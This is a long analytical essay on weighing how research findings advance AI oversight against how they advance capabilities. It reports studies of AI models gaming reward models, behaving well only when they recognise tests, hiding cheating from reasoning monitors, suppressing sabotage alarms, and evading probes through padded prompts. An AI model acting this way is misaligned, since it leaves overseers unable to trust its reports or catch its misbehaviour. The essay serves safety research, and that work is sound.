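A tool that works can go unused because it costs too much. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that having a second language model read everything the first one handles could double the cost of running the first. Developers may also wait for an incident before adopting a tool. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company was already monitoring its employees' coding agents and many training runs before the Hugging Face break-in, which started in evaluations. It then extended monitoring to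 all of Astra's work with tools, including evaluations.

Even a correct alarm can fail to prompt a response. OpenAI's system ranks alarms by urgency, and only those at the top rank page the security team. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage, the model sometimes kept the alarm below that rank. In the formula, this lowers *a* even when *c* is high.

### An audit with a known answer

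The exercise Amodei described, in which teams at Anthropic looked for a planted flaw, is one of the best tests so far of whether people can find a hidden problem. Samuel Marks and colleagues published it in 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a model about errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that it had only been taught about, so it had picked up a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

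Four teams had three days to investigate the model, without knowing its aim or how it had acquired that aim. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. They used several methods, including sparse autoencoders (a tool for finding features), hostile questioning and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it did not find the aim.

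The design is strong because the organisers knew the answer and the investigators didn't. But the sample is very small, with one model and four teams. The exercise also can't show how much interpretability contributed, because every successful team could search the training data, which included documents describing the errors. A flaw that nobody planted might leave no such documents. The result supports giving auditors deep access more than it supports any one tool.

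Anthropic later used interpretability on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, a case Google DeepMind's interpretability team recounts in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that represented awareness of being tested. When they used the steering method to subtract it, the rate rose to about 8%.

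This is a gain for oversight, because the company would otherwise have had a falsely reassuring number. But the subtraction only partly removed the awareness, so the 8% figure may still be too low. More realistic tests might have exposed the same behaviour, but would probably have taken longer to build.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler probes

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal activity h as a sum of many directions:

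h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each direction d stands for a feature, and f is how strongly that feature is active. There are many more directions than entries in h, but training pushes most of the f values to zero, so only a few features are active at a time. No one specifies the features in advance. Researchers hoped the autoencoder would find the model's own concepts and that people could then read them.

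A linear probe is much simpler. It computes a weighted sum of the entries of h and turns this into a probability. It learns the weights from labelled examples, so it can detect only what somebody has thought to label.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the two in 2025 at recognising harmful requests to Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion weights. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with disguises that had not appeared in training. Some test prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters. The team expected a probe built on a few autoencoder features to do well on the new prompts because it would be less able to pick up accidental patterns.

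The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples, and one that used about 20 features fit them but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of h, and these did worse too, so the autoencoder was apparently discarding information that mattered.

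The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The team then removed these differences. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, reported that simple methods found bad data about as well. Smith and colleagues still think autoencoders are useful for exploring a puzzling model when nobody knows in advance what to label, as in the auditing exercise.

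DeepMind's team moved most of its effort elsewhere. It regretted spending much of 2024 improving how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct h with few features, because a better score didn't show that anyone could do anything new with the autoencoder. The team now starts from a task that matters outside interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that probes are "a really simple, really boring technique that actually work."

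One commenter on the team's post objected that nobody can foresee the uses of the most important discoveries, and that Newton could hardly have listed the uses of mechanics in advance. That is a fair defence of basic research that has no foreseeable oversight tool. Another commenter replied that the same open-ended curiosity had driven much of AI's progress. Unforeseen uses can also advance capabilities, so they aren't a reason to expect oversight to gain more than capabilities.

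### Probes in deployed Gemini models

By January 2026, some of the same researchers had helped Google put probes into the public versions of Gemini to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Researchers had introduced linear probes in 2016, so the technique took almost a decade to reach this use. For most of that time, though, no model was capable enough to need such a monitor.

A probe takes very little extra compute to run, because the model already computes h when it reads a prompt. Long prompts were difficult for a basic probe, which scores every token and averages the scores. If an attacker puts a short harmful request in front of several hundred thousand tokens of ordinary code, the average hardly changes. Kramár and colleagues instead averaged the scores over windows of ten tokens and took the highest window average. The table gives error rates on four of their nine test sets.

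| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed attacks, disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe (weights tokens by relevance) | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Probe with ten-token windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

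Without the tests on long prompts, Google could have deployed a probe that missed almost every attack in them. Barez and colleagues list failure in deployment among the main risks of interpretability, and this is a clear example. Training directly on long prompts would also have solved the problem, but at 22 times the training cost. Relying on the highest score in a prompt can cause false alarms, because a longer prompt has more chances to trigger one. One version that used the highest single-token score flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

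False alarms matter a lot because attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. In a million short prompts, the window probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks but also raise about 7,000 false alarms, too many for people to review. Kramár and colleagues therefore weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They also used the probe alone for clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% in one setting, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, although these comparisons are very uncertain. A cheaper setting still outperformed Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

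The probes bring u in the formula close to 1 with almost no extra compute. Their c is high for plain requests but low for determined attackers, who can keep rewording a request until it passes. The researchers acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

They also used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, to look for new probe designs, and it found one about as good as theirs. If AI speeds up this kind of work as much as it speeds up capabilities research, building tools may take much less time, but testing and adoption depend more on people.

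### Filtering hazardous training data

Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. A program first checked every document against a list of words and kept those with fewer than two matches, over 90% of the total. In one version, a small language model then read the rest and decided which to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute.

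The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter, and gave them multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. They first had to repair the test, because always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version that didn't present the possible answers side by side. The team saw no loss on unrelated subjects.

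Filtering matters most for open models, because anyone can retrain them. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually failed within several hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models held up through 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This was the longest retraining attack anyone had reported on a language model of at least a billion weights, but it took only 17 hours on two chips, and a government or a large company could run a much longer one.

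A more basic limit of the filter is that the filtered models used the relevant passage as well as the unfiltered ones did when the team put it in the prompt. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal activity on hazardous subjects, helped prevent this. No combination of defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with passages supplied in the prompt.

Filtering also has to happen before pre-training, so a finding that improves it can help only with models trained later. Several large developers have said that they filter hazardous data, but when O'Brien and colleagues wrote, none had explained precisely what it removed or how well that worked, so outsiders couldn't estimate u or c.

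This success took little basic understanding, since a word list and a small classifier did most of the filtering. A new method for tracing skills back to documents would therefore help only if it found hazardous documents that a simple filter misses, or kept harmless ones that the filter removes.

### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

So far the worst outcome for oversight has been a tool that doesn't work. Knowledge of algorithms can also make existing tools work less well.

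An ordinary transformer sends each token through a fixed stack of layers, probably about 100 in a leading model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. Some problems need more consecutive steps than that, and the model can carry results from the top of the stack back to the bottom only by writing a token and reading it on the next pass. So it has to write out its working on hard problems, and a monitor can read this chain of thought. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, calls this lucky, since nobody designed transformers to be readable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers.

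With recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, the model sends its internal activity through some of the same layers several times before it writes anything. If the stack has L layers and the model runs k of them R times, each token gets

L + k(R − 1)

steps. With 100 layers, of which 40 run five times, that makes 260. A calculation that needs 1,000 steps in a row then requires at least four written tokens instead of ten. (These numbers are only an illustration.) The extra steps exist only as long lists of numbers, which people can't yet read reliably.

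A Bloomberg column in Mint compares the method to an assembly line where a few workstations handle the product repeatedly. The method needs no new weights for the additional steps, and it can reduce the computing power that each prompt takes. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) notes that many businesses were complaining about the price of the best models. The developer therefore has a strong commercial reason to use a design that also makes the reasoning shorter.

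Just before Astra's release in September 2026, the news outlet *The Information* reported that part of the model worked this way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that they had limited the loops so that Astra's reasoning stayed readable. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because they expected other companies to copy the method and take it further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had reconstructed the Hugging Face break-in partly by reading the agents' reasoning.

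OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In these tests, Astra does a task and another model, the monitor, tries to work out something about how Astra did it, such as whether a hint influenced the answer. The score combines how often the monitor catches the behaviour with how often it correctly clears the model, so a monitor that flags everything gets no credit. Monitors that read Astra's reasoning scored lower than they had with Sol, mostly because Astra wrote less, sometimes nothing at all, and left out evidence. When Astra wrote at length, most of the gap disappeared. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions scored somewhat higher than they had with Sol.

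Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow odd rules while reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. A model with that much control could more easily keep a plan out of its written reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, so the danger may be largely confined to tasks it can do without written reasoning, but Astra can do many more of these than earlier models could.

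It isn't clear how much of this is due to recurrent depth. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture didn't cause the increase in control. But it also found that control increased along with the ability to work without written reasoning, which loops would be expected to improve. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki attributes that ability to better pre-training. He adds that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and that their reasoning increasingly mixes with messages and tool use, which OpenAI has to supervise. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to compare otherwise similar models with and without loops.

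A model can become harder to oversee without behaving worse. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, its monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra mentioned that it might be in a test more often (9.6% of tasks against 2.8%), but the improvement was about as large on tasks where neither model mentioned it. If a model wrote down everything relevant, this would show that the improvement didn't come from noticing the test, but when a model writes less, it is harder for an overseer to rule out that it noticed without saying so.

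OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company now monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, which takes significant computing power. In one set of sabotage tests, a specialised monitor with access to both reasoning and actions missed almost no sabotage. OpenAI also says it won't accept a further loss of monitoring beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned.

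### Penalties on written reasoning

Knowledge of training can also help developers avoid methods that weaken oversight. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, for example by making the tests pass without writing working code. A second model read its reasoning, and the team lowered the reward whenever this monitor found signs of cheating. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked.

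The model can avoid such a penalty by not mentioning the cheating, much as it can learn to evade a probe that developers use in training. Baker and colleagues therefore advise against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning. Pachocki says OpenAI has tried not to supervise the reasoning at all since its first reasoning models, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there.

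Any developer can apply a finding like this to oversight unusually fast, because it requires no new tool, only leaving the reasoning out of the penalty in the next training run. The finding also offers little to someone who only wants a stronger model. But following this rule isn't enough to keep reasoning readable. Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor even though OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant pressure of this kind acted on the model directly.

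### Questions for a claimed benefit

Someone who expects a finding to help oversight should be able to answer most of these questions. Several examples concern a new method for tracing a model's skills to its training documents.

- *What could an overseer do without it?* The tracing method should compete with a word list and a small classifier on the same budget. An explanation of why Muon works would probably fail here, since it gives an overseer nothing new to do.
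- *Has it found something that its users didn't know and the testers did?* One team could add a few hundred documents that teach a model an odd habit, and another could use the method to look for them.
- *Does it work on the models and inputs that matter?* Success on a model with one billion weights is weak evidence about one a thousand times larger, and a test in English may say little about other languages.
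- *How much will it cover, and who will pay?* A laboratory might trace a few worrying answers after an incident but be unable to afford the same for every skill a model has.
- *Who will act on the result?* Someone needs the authority to remove the documents, even if the model then gets worse at something customers want.
- *Will anything push against it?* If authors of harmful documents can find out how the method works, they may write around it.
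- *Which model will benefit first?* If the next large training run starts in a month and the method needs six, it can help to explain that model but not to choose its data.
- *What will overseers lose?* If the finding also lets a model do more before it writes anything, existing monitors will catch less, and the estimate has to subtract that loss.

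## Comparing the two effects

In their 2023 post on publishing interpretability research, Hobbhahn and Chan propose judging a piece of work by how easily it advances alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend, which oversight helps with) relative to how much others could use it to advance capabilities. They gave no single answer for interpretability research as a whole, because it depends on the kind of work. Their criterion also works for other findings.

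They considered fundamental insights into how networks work the riskiest, since these can lead to new architectures or training methods. They thought techniques that only detect something, such as probes, were less risky, and that a paper finding one more circuit carried very little risk. The cases so far mostly fit this ranking. Induction heads contributed to new designs, while Google's probes for detecting cyberattacks have had no known effect on capabilities. But a probe can become riskier when a developer uses it in training.

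Months of ordinary progress are a convenient common unit for comparing the two gains. By this measure, a finding that saves both fields the same amount of work helps oversight more, because far fewer people work on it. That seems to favour publishing. If 5,000 people work on capabilities and 100 on oversight, saving each group 500 person-months brings capabilities forward by three days and oversight by five months. However, a larger field also has more people who can build on the finding, and Hobbhahn and Chan note that most machine-learning researchers who read such research don't work on alignment. If the finding instead makes everyone in both fields 2% more productive, the smaller field gains no advantage.

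### Adding the delays

A finding that advances oversight much more than capabilities can still do harm if the capability gain comes first. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a finding advances capabilities by a = 1 month after a delay of p = 3 months, and advances oversight by b = 3 months after a longer delay of q = 15 months. The gap is the number of months by which oversight lags behind what the strongest models require.

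| Time since the finding | Capabilities | Oversight | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0 to 3 | No change | No change | None |
| Months 3 to 15 | 1 month ahead | No change | 1 month wider |
| After month 15 | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 2 months narrower |

The finding makes the gap a month wider for a year, then two months narrower than it would have been. If, during that year, capabilities reach a level at which weak oversight could be catastrophic, the finding will only have done harm. If they reach it later, people will have had two more months to prepare.

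Let x be the chance that the dangerous level arrives during that year, assuming it hasn't arrived by month 3. The average change in the gap at the moment of danger is

x·a + (1 − x)(a − b) = a − b(1 − x)

so the finding helps on average only if b(1 − x) is greater than a. With these numbers, x has to be below two thirds. If b were only 1.2, x would have to be below one sixth. Two people can therefore agree on everything about a finding and still disagree about publishing it, because one expects dangerous AI within a year and the other in ten.

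The model simplifies a lot. In reality, both gains would arrive gradually, and widening the gap by a month may do much more harm at some times than at others. If a monitor has to reach a certain quality to be useful, two months could determine whether it is useful or have no effect. Different dangers also arrive at different times, so a finding might come too late to help against cyberattacks but in time to help against another danger.

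AI-assisted research can reverse the verdict without changing a or b. Suppose capabilities would have reached the dangerous level in month 20, after the oversight tool was ready in month 15. Kwa calculated that AI might speed up research about 1.8 times. At that rate, capabilities would reach the dangerous level in about month 11, though the real speed-up would probably be smaller because AI doesn't make chips arrive sooner. If building the oversight tool takes 6 of those 15 months, and AI speeds up only that part, the tool is ready in month 12, which is too late. If AI speeds up testing and adoption just as much, the tool is ready in month 8. A laboratory therefore makes its own findings more dangerous if it automates capabilities research while its oversight still depends on people to run tests and make decisions.

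### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Estimating b requires measuring safety, but some measures of safety improve whenever a model becomes more capable. The comparison could then count the same capability gain as both a harm and a benefit. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how common such measures are.

They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including MMLU and tests of mathematics and common sense, and rescaled every test to have the same average and spread. They then computed the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the test scores on which the models differ most:

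capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is a model's rescaled score on a test and w is that test's weight. The single number calculated from these captured about 71% of the variation in the scores, so a model that did well on one test tended to do well on the others.

Finally, they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and they treated any correlation below 0.4 as low. In the results selected here, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

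| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resists attacks that a program optimised | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
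| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company could raise those scores by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. If the negative correlations hold, a finding that only makes models more capable will also tend to make them more sycophantic and more useful to someone building a weapon. Whoever holds the finding should count that as a harm.

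Later work confirms that the choice of measure matters greatly. TruthfulQA mostly rewards knowing the facts, so Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured honesty separately from knowledge in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked models about a fact neutrally, then asked again in a situation that gave them a reason to answer falsely, and counted a lie when the second answer contradicted the first. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, found almost no correlation (0.10) between safety and general capability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several benchmarks with preliminary evidence that more capable models misbehave more or are easier to attack.

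In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and could use 48 of them. In line with the earlier result, benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another. Accuracy on the BBQ test, often the only bias figure that companies report for a new model, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models differently. In a subset of the tests, a shared scoring method predicted agreement better than a shared subject. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) examined nine measures that *Safetywashing* had found not to track capability. Many of these barely correlated with one another, apart from the three that test jailbreaks.

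Safety is evidently not a single quantity, so an estimate of b should name the problem that the finding helps with and consider how bad that problem is. Most benchmarks are little help with judging severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of 210 benchmarks reduce safety to a pass or fail rate and ignore severity.

Correlations from a few dozen models can also be unreliable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges whether they were unsafe. With nine models, the correlation between MMLU score and the share of harmless records correctly cleared was 0.85. With 20 models, it was 0.16. When the researchers instead averaged accuracy on harmless and unsafe records, the correlation with MMLU for the same 20 models was 0.71. The largest correlations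 in *Safetywashing* are unlikely to disappear this way, but the moderate ones might.

### What a correlation can't show about one finding

All of these studies compare finished models that differ in size, data and training at once, but someone judging a finding wants to know the effect of one change. The same benchmark can give different results for these two comparisons. For example, the Brier score measures the squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. Ren and colleagues found that it correlates almost perfectly with accuracy across language models (0.96), because it improves whenever a model answers more questions correctly. But if someone applies a new calibration method to a single model without changing its answers, the Brier score may measure the method's effect quite well.

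A low correlation also doesn't show that work on a property has no effect on capabilities, as the case of induction heads illustrates. *Safetywashing* left out transparency research because it had no established benchmarks, so the paper offers no direct evidence about interpretability. It also measures how models behave, not how well people can see and correct what models do.

A more direct test is to apply the finding to one of two otherwise identical models, using the same compute for both, and compare their capabilities and the share of planted problems that overseers catch in each. This would have exposed the weakness of sparse autoencoders as monitors, for example. But it can't measure what other people will later build on a finding, so it would have found no capability gain from induction heads when Anthropic first described them.

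### Whether interpretability favours defenders

Hobbhahn's earlier post, *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, was more optimistic than the one with Chan and borrowed an idea from biosecurity. Better ventilation protects people from many viruses and doesn't help anyone make one. Creating a dangerous virus to develop a vaccine is much worse, since the virus then certainly exists and the vaccine may not work. Hobbhahn thought many interpretability tools were like ventilation. An overseer can act immediately on what a tool reveals, for instance by switching off a dangerous model, whereas an engineer with the same information still has to invent an improvement. Oversight also needs understanding in a way that capabilities work doesn't, since engineers can raise a score by trial and error.

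The first of these arguments applies to a finished tool, and a new finding can be years from becoming one, as with linear probes. The second is a good reason to expect a large b, but it doesn't shorten q, so developers could still use a finding in a training run before anyone uses it for oversight, even if it is badly needed there.

Hobbhahn made exceptions for detailed knowledge of a single phenomenon and for cases where people know how to improve a model without knowing why the improvement works, as with scaling laws. One example was Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking, in which a small network that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule. Hobbhahn saw some chance that engineers would eventually use the analysis to make models learn faster, but thought Nanda was right to publish it. Nanda replied in the comments that toy models are far from the leading ones and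 that such an indirect effect is extremely hard to model.

Another commenter questioned the defender's advantage because a future model will probably read about any published tool during training, and a misaligned one could use that knowledge to evade the tool. If so, publishing a monitoring method may reduce its b over time, though keeping it secret would leave fewer people to find its flaws.

### Gains that would come anyway

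Many researchers worry less about capability gains because somebody else would soon have made them. The safety researcher Paul Christiano made this argument about RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He argued that other methods worked nearly as well, and that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain companies were to adopt it. He expected safety research in general to contribute only a small part of capabilities progress, since few people do it and they aren't trying to advance capabilities.

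*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes this. It points out that only a few researchers work at the leading edge, so even obvious ideas can go unused for years. Asking a model to reason step by step, for example, took a few years to spread beyond a small group of enthusiasts. Small accelerations also add up if every safety researcher excuses one in this way. The paper further claims that progress compounds, so a small gain now grows into a large one later.

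A commenter with experience at DeepMind objected to that last claim. If capabilities C grow exponentially, so that dC/dt = kC, a one-off improvement brings every later level forward by the same amount of time, as in the lead-time formula. For example, if C doubles every year, a 10% improvement brings every later level forward by about seven weeks.

Faster-than-exponential growth is different, as another commenter suggested. If dC/dt = kC², the time left until C grows without limit is 1/(kC), so raising C by 10% cuts the remaining time by 9%. That is about 11 months if ten years remain and about one month if one year remains. The feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe, with r above 1, would behave more like this once AI did all the research. The case for compounding therefore depends on how strongly AI speeds up its own development, and the post gives no evidence about that.

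Publishing a finding also brings less benefit if someone else would have made it anyway. In the delay model, suppose they would have made it nine months later. Publishing now then widens the gap by one month from month 3 to month 12, narrows it by three months from month 15 to month 24, and makes no difference after that. Anyone who dismisses the harm because the finding was coming anyway has to discount the oversight gain for the same reason. Ren and colleagues argue similarly that researchers should put less effort into safety properties that improve with capability, since more capable models will probably have them anyway.

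### Stored-up progress

Christiano also worried that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt later. Researchers call the unused potential that builds up in the meantime an overhang. Christiano argues in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that publishing what existing models can and can't do significantly reduces risk, even if it attracts investment. In the delay model, such information could have a short q, because people can act on a test result without waiting for anyone to build a tool.

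*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that nobody can use up an overhang without discovering new capabilities. One commenter set two demanding conditions for calling it clearly good to use up an overhang. Someone must be almost certain to do it eventually, and doing it early must have no further effects, such as attracting more money.

Most research on overhangs concerns a pause of the whole field, after which developers might use several years' worth of better chips all at once. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for precedents and found none. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* explains that a pause might not end in a jump because it would also reduce investment in chips, infrastructure and research, and fewer people would enter the field. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that a very large training run goes better if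 the developer did a smaller one the year before, and that AI products provide revenue and tools for further progress. A pause would leave the field short of all of these.

These replies only partly apply to withholding a single finding. Keeping one optimizer secret doesn't slow chip production, so developers could use it at full scale as soon as it came out. But capabilities would jump only by the finding's own gain, to roughly where early publication would have put them. The drawback of withholding is that this gain arrives suddenly, which gives people less time to learn from models of intermediate strength. That hardly matters for a finding worth two weeks of progress, but it could matter a lot if the finding is worth a year or its gain grows as developers get more chips.

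### Work that serves both ends

Another objection is that capabilities research can't be weighed against safety research because they are the same research. One person Hobbhahn and Chan consulted thought that proper alignment requires understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training. Anyone who knew that much could probably also build far better models than today's. Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that interpretability's usefulness for safety grows roughly in proportion to its usefulness for capabilities. If so, interpretability has done little for capabilities so far mainly because it isn't yet good enough to be of much use for either.

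The findings so far don't seem to help oversight and capabilities proportionally. OpenAI's finding about penalties on written reasoning mainly helped oversight, while Muon mainly helped capabilities. Another researcher in Hobbhahn and Chan's post observed that most methods for making networks more interpretable also make them perform worse. But these examples come from a time of shallow understanding, and the two effects could become more proportional as understanding deepens.

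Weighing the two effects would still be useful even if they were strictly proportional. If every finding advanced oversight by three months for each month it advanced capabilities, the ratio would be the same for all findings, but the delays before they took effect could still differ. In some circumstances, a finding that overseers could use within weeks would be worth publishing, while one that took them two years to use would not.

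*Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* proposes replacing that distinction with one within capabilities, between improving the current kind of model and discovering a new kind. Its author thinks most interpretability does little to improve current models, since engineers can test small changes faster than anyone can interpret the results, though tools for visualising training are an exception. The author is less sure about its effect on discovering new kinds of model, and imagines a result so useful that the whole field turns to interpretability for ideas. Such a result would speed up progress for years, so an estimate of its immediate saving in compute would miss most of the effect.

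### Effects too uncertain to weigh

Nanda told Hobbhahn and Chan that researchers should ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities without improving anyone's understanding of models. Nanda thought that tracing indirect effects beyond that is too hard to be worthwhile and tends to paralyse people, especially newcomers whose first projects are very unlikely to matter either way. The effects can be hard to judge even in hindsight because, as *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* points out, developers who build on an interpretability result might have made even more progress with their usual methods.

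This is good advice for most findings, but it can fail for the few that matter most. Hobbhahn and Chan expect a small number of publications to have most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one. Suppose a finding has a 95% chance of advancing capabilities by three days and a 5% chance of advancing them by two years. The most likely advance is three days, but the average is about 1.3 months. The oversight gain may be just as skewed, so a researcher who considers the worst case for capabilities should also consider the best case for oversight.

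Rough ranges are often enough to compare the two effects. Describing one more circuit in an existing model would plausibly speed up capabilities by a few days at most, and almost any benefit to oversight outweighs that. For a new explanation of why a training method works, the ranges for the two effects may overlap so much that the conclusion depends on one assumption, such as whether the capability gain grows with scale. The holder of the finding can then test that assumption before publishing, since publication can't be undone.

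The remaining dispute is over the burden of proof. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* demands overwhelming evidence from anyone who wants to advance capabilities for the sake of safety, because people can gain money and prestige by finding arguments for doing so persuasive. The commenter from DeepMind replied that safety researchers there felt the opposite pressure, from colleagues who approved of safety work and from their own discomfort at contributing to the danger. Both kinds of incentive can distort an estimate, and they vary between workplaces. A laboratory that would profit from a finding should therefore ask someone with no stake in it to estimate a, b and the delays independently.

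## Choosing what to publish, delay or withhold

Someone who has compared the two effects has several options, from most to least open: publish everything, publish the results without the method, delay publication, share the finding with people they trust, show it only to evaluators, keep it inside their organisation, or not do the work at all. Each step towards secrecy keeps the finding from more people who would use it to build stronger models, but also from more people who might spot a mistake in it or turn it into a tool for oversight.

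### Full publication

Publishing everything gives no protection against a capability gain, but it gives oversight the fastest start, because anyone can begin building oversight tools. It also lets outsiders catch errors that a laboratory might still believe if it had kept its results to itself. Besiroglu and colleagues could correct the Chinchilla constants because the original paper had printed its data in a figure. Wen and colleagues could test new optimizers because the inventors had released them, and found that they saved less than the inventors had claimed.

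Hobbhahn and Chan, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, add that people explain their work better and check it more carefully when they know others will read it. They also point out that researchers with few connections never see private drafts and need publications to get a job. If solving alignment takes many people combining partial approaches, secrecy excludes some of them. Barez and colleagues published openly, releasing code with their survey so that readers can reproduce key findings.

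Openness also affects who holds power. If only a few companies know how to build and inspect the best models, academics and officials depend on those companies for what they know about AI. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that open research lets outsiders see some of what laboratories are working on, which they need to hold the laboratories to account.

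The same paper discusses when publishing helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers gain most if they are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Defenders gain if a good remedy exists and spreads easily. Software flaws often meet both conditions, since programmers can write a patch within weeks and computers install it automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time. Publishing how to enrich uranium is worse still, because a centrifuge design doesn't help defenders build protection such as bunkers.

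Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often more like the locks. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone, and nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, though they leave out the other benefits of open science.

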